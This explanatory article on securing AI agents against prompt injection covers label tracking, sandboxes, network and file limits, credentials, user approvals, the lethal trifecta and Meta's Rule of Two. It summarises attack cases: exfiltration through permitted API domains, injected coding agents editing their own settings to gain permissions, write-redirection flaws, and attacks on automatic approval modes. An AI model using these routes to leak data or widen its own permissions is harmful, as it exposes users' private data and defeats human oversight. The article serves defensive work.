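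This share depended on how the agents were connected. The tasks had five working agents and 20 tool calls, four of which introduced a restrictive label. Sending everything through a central coordinator raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct communication, because the coordinator was an extra stop where labels could mix. Direct links avoid this but are harder to monitor, since connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. No arrangement eliminated the problem, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

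### Exceptions

Treating untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement. It is safest when the data can take only a few forms. If the quarantined model has to return two times of day, the museum's page can't use them to pass an instruction to the planner, though the times may still be wrong.

FIDES offers an optional exception of this kind for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at a run can't tell whether such a value was a harmless exception or a real leak. Their language requires an explicit "endorse" command for each exception, so a reviewer can find them all in the program. They also prove that endorsing a value as trustworthy doesn't weaken the protection of secrets. A mistaken endorsement could lead an agent to act on the wrong opening hours, but it wouldn't remove the secrecy label from the user's bank balance.

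Asking the user to approve each exception is simpler to build, but Willison expects people to start clicking "OK" without reading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) cites recent work on planning around the labels so that the agent asks less often. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes safe, automatic rules for removing labels as necessary to keep strict tracking from making agents unusable.

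Any such rule is hard to apply to an interpreter's output, which can be any kind of text. If the user only wants to read a decoded passage, the application can display it without endorsing anything. But if the user asks the agent to carry out the steps in an encoded file, someone has to endorse the instructions, and no format restriction can distinguish the file's legitimate steps from one that an attacker has added.

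## What limits the damage when the model is fooled?

If filters and labels fail to stop an instruction and the model is about to obey it, the outcome depends on what the agent can do. The marmalade instruction needs no tools, so the stray word would reach the answer whatever limits the developer had set. A more harmful version of the museum's encrypted text might tell the assistant to find the user's tax return and send it to the attacker. That attack succeeds only if a program decrypts the text, the model obeys the result, and some tool reads the file and sends it.

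Fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment still apply when the model is fooled. Anthropic argues for such limits rather than relying solely on permission prompts or the model's own safeguards, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026).

### What a sandbox protects

A sandbox separates the code inside it from the host computer. If the decryption program also tries to delete the host's files, the attempt should fail. But the user's data is often inside the sandbox too. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* explains that any file in the model's input automatically goes into the sandbox. If the user had attached the tax return to the chat, the attacker's program could read it without escaping the sandbox.

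The sandbox also doesn't control the model's other tools, such as the browsing tool through which Grok leaked a user's data. Sometimes code in the sandbox can call those tools itself. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a container with no internet access, but recent versions of the tool let code in the container call other tools in the same request. If a developer makes an email tool available this way, the code can send email even though the container is offline.

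Some sandboxes cover less than a user might expect. The built-in sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers only shell commands. The file tools, web tools and local MCP servers run outside it, and its list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetch tool. Anthropic suggests running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine to put everything behind one boundary.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends enforcing the boundary in the operating system, whose rules apply both to the program a tool call runs and to any other program it starts. An application can inspect the tool call before it runs, but it can't see or control a second program started by the first.

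### Outbound network limits

NVIDIA's first mandatory control is to block network connections except to known destinations. This can stop the tax return from leaving the machine and makes it harder for an attacker to take remote control. The model can still decrypt and follow the instruction, and the agent can still delete or alter anything it has access to.

The permitted routes can also leak data. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025) summarizes Johann Rehberger's series of findings about AI tools, mostly coding agents, published daily in August 2025. At the time, Claude Code ran only a few commands without asking for approval. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* shows that several of these could send data to an outsider. Some other products allowed connections to entire cloud-hosting domains, where an attacker could rent a server.

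Later that year, Rehberger got data out of Claude's code interpreter. Anthropic's API was among the permitted destinations, and Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes using it to send data the user could access to the attacker's Anthropic account. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that the attack needed network access, which some plans had on by default. In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor used the same permitted domain against another product, Claude Cowork, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

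In these cases the agent contacted only approved domains. So a developer has to consider who can receive data at a domain, as well as who owns it. OpenAI's *Shell* tells developers to allow only trusted domains "that attackers cannot use to receive exfiltrated data".

In June 2026 OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts outbound requests that could carry private data. Willison likes that its limits don't depend on an AI system judging each request. OpenAI warns that an injection can still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a response.

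### Network settings in current code interpreters

OpenAI and Anthropic both vary their network access defaults by product. OpenAI still gave hosted shell containers no outbound access by default in November 2026, but the newer sandboxes it hosts for agents allow network access by default. Anthropic keeps the interpreter in its developer interface offline, while its Claude apps offer several levels of access, and Anthropic sets the default for each plan. "Package managers" in the table are services from which programs download software.

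| Product | Default network access | Available changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hosted shell | None | An administrator lists permitted domains, and each request must also turn access on |
| OpenAI-hosted sandboxes for agents | Open, unless a saved template restricts it | Block access, or permit 1 to 100 exact host names |
| Anthropic code execution tool | None | None |
| Claude apps, Team plans | Package managers only | Block access, add domains, or open nearly all of the internet |
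| Claude apps, new Enterprise organizations | None | The same options |

A developer who moved an agent from OpenAI's hosted shell to its hosted sandboxes would therefore give the agent open network access unless they changed the setting. They couldn't restrict that access if the agent used MCP servers running inside the sandbox, because those servers currently require it to be open. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a separate on-or-off setting for each environment in Codex, the company's coding agent, with an optional list of permitted domains.

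### Restricted file writes

NVIDIA's other two mandatory controls concern writing files. The first blocks writes outside the agent's workspace, the folder set aside for the task. Some files elsewhere run automatically, for example when the user opens a terminal, so an attacker who can change one may get code to run later, outside the sandbox.

The second protects configuration files, even those inside the workspace. In two of Rehberger's August 2025 findings, an injection could make a coding agent (Amp in one, GitHub Copilot in the other) edit its own settings and so gain permission to run more commands. NVIDIA recommends blocking the agent from editing these files even with the user's approval, so that the user has to change them by hand.

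Limits on file writes help keep an attack from outlasting the task or widening the agent's permissions. They don't prevent the model from reading the tax return or falsifying a report it is supposed to write. The decryption program could also save its instruction inside the workspace, where a later session could read it. Anthropic's interpreter lets a developer return to the same container for up to 30 days. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime so that code and secrets don't accumulate.

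A sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. Anthropic explains that an agent without network isolation could send out sensitive files, and one without file isolation could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

### Short-lived credentials

Agents often hold credentials for other services, such as passwords or access tokens. If the attacker's program can read a credential, it may be able to send it to the attacker. A stolen credential does less damage if it expires after an hour or only permits reading a single folder.

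Keeping real credentials out of the sandbox is safer still. In OpenAI's hosted shell, the model and its programs receive only a placeholder such as "$API_KEY". A separate program replaces this with the real credential in requests to approved destinations. NVIDIA recommends a similar approach, which it calls secret injection.

This makes it hard to steal the credential but doesn't prevent the fooled agent from using it. In 2023, ChatGPT could read users' email through Zapier without revealing their tokens. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized. For coding agents, Willison suggests using credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a theft costs less.

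### Approval of fully resolved arguments

An application can also ask the user for approval before the agent acts. The request should show the actual file, address or recipient, after the software has followed every shortcut and filled in every variable.

In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in several vendors' coding assistants that let a malicious project show the user one file while the assistant wrote to another, outside the workspace. As summarized by AI Agent Store (2026), Wiz recommends working out the true destination first, blocking writes outside the workspace, and never writing before the user has given accurate, explicit approval.

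If the user is asked to approve sending the tax return to an unfamiliar address, they have a good chance of stopping the attack at its last step. A request to run the decryption program tells them much less, because the program looks ordinary and the instruction is still encrypted. Approval also doesn't help much when the request accurately shows an argument that is itself false, such as the attacker's email address given as the doctor's.

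NVIDIA recommends asking for approval every time an action would break the sandbox's normal limits. It says one approval should not cover later actions too, because an injection might arrive between the first action and the second.

### The lethal trifecta

These controls interact, so it helps to consider an agent's abilities together. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) identifies three that allow data theft when combined: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find the private data and send it to the attacker.

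A useful email assistant has all three almost by definition, since it reads messages from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Its developer could break the combination by letting it write drafts that only the user can send. The assistant would still save time, but it could no longer answer routine questions overnight.

Even that needs care, because data can leave in unexpected ways. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The product could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and those messages could contain external images. When the user opened a message, loading the images could pass data to an attacker.

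Willison favors removing an ability because detection isn't reliable enough. He calls a claimed detection rate of 95 percent "very much a failing grade" in web security. He generally finds external communication the easiest of the three to remove. Users who connect MCP servers from different sources have to check the combination themselves, because no single vendor controls it.

The trifecta is about stealing data, so it doesn't cover an agent that can delete the tax return but can't send it out.

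### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) adapts Willison's idea to cover such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

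"Changing state" includes actions such as deleting a file or making a booking. An agent that needs all three properties must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that reads the web and holds the user's private details, so it has A and B. Meta limits C by requiring a person to confirm every reservation or payment and by barring the assistant from opening web addresses it has constructed itself. This would make the attack on the tax return much harder, but the assistant could no longer book a cheap seat while its user was asleep.

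The rule is stricter than the trifecta for some agents. Suppose a shop's agent reads customers' complaints and updates orders in an internal database but can't communicate externally. It lacks one part of the trifecta but has all three of Meta's properties, so someone would have to supervise it.

Meta also describes an internal coding agent that has properties B and C but avoids A by accepting only data from trusted authors. If the agent has a code interpreter, the author filter also needs provenance labels that survive decoding. Otherwise, a stranger's encoded text could pass as internal data and give the agent all three properties.

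An agent can change its combination during a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the web first, then permanently gives up communication before it opens internal systems. But the web text remains in the context, and the rule's definition of C also covers changing anything important, so the agent must lose that ability too.

Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't deal with lesser harms such as misinformation in a response. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning.

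### Approval fatigue and automatic approval

Users do confirm warnings blindly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment and each saw a clearly dangerous command in one permission request. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

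Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier that reviews each tool call. It blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and people may be less careful in a test environment than with their own files. But the gap is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue.

The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each for Anthropic, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent, so this test can't show how much the classifier adds. The attacks had also been optimized against an older Claude model and didn't adapt to auto mode.

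Automatic approval has done worse in other tests. Machine Heart reports in *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* that an earlier version of auto mode missed 81 percent of the risky actions in a test of 128 ambiguous scenarios. In July 2026, Milanov and Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute showed that an attacker could get coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to run malicious code when users asked the agents to check untrusted software for security flaws.

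Rehberger then attacked auto mode directly. He claims an 80 percent success rate, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. A reader pointed out that Claude never obeyed an instruction from the attacker's website. Ordinary-looking code did something harmful because of the files around it. The attack therefore differs from those in the Trajectory Labs test and is closer to those in which an interpreter's code does the damage itself.

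Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Rehberger advises running unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, restricting their outbound connections, monitoring them, and keeping home folders and credentials out of their reach.
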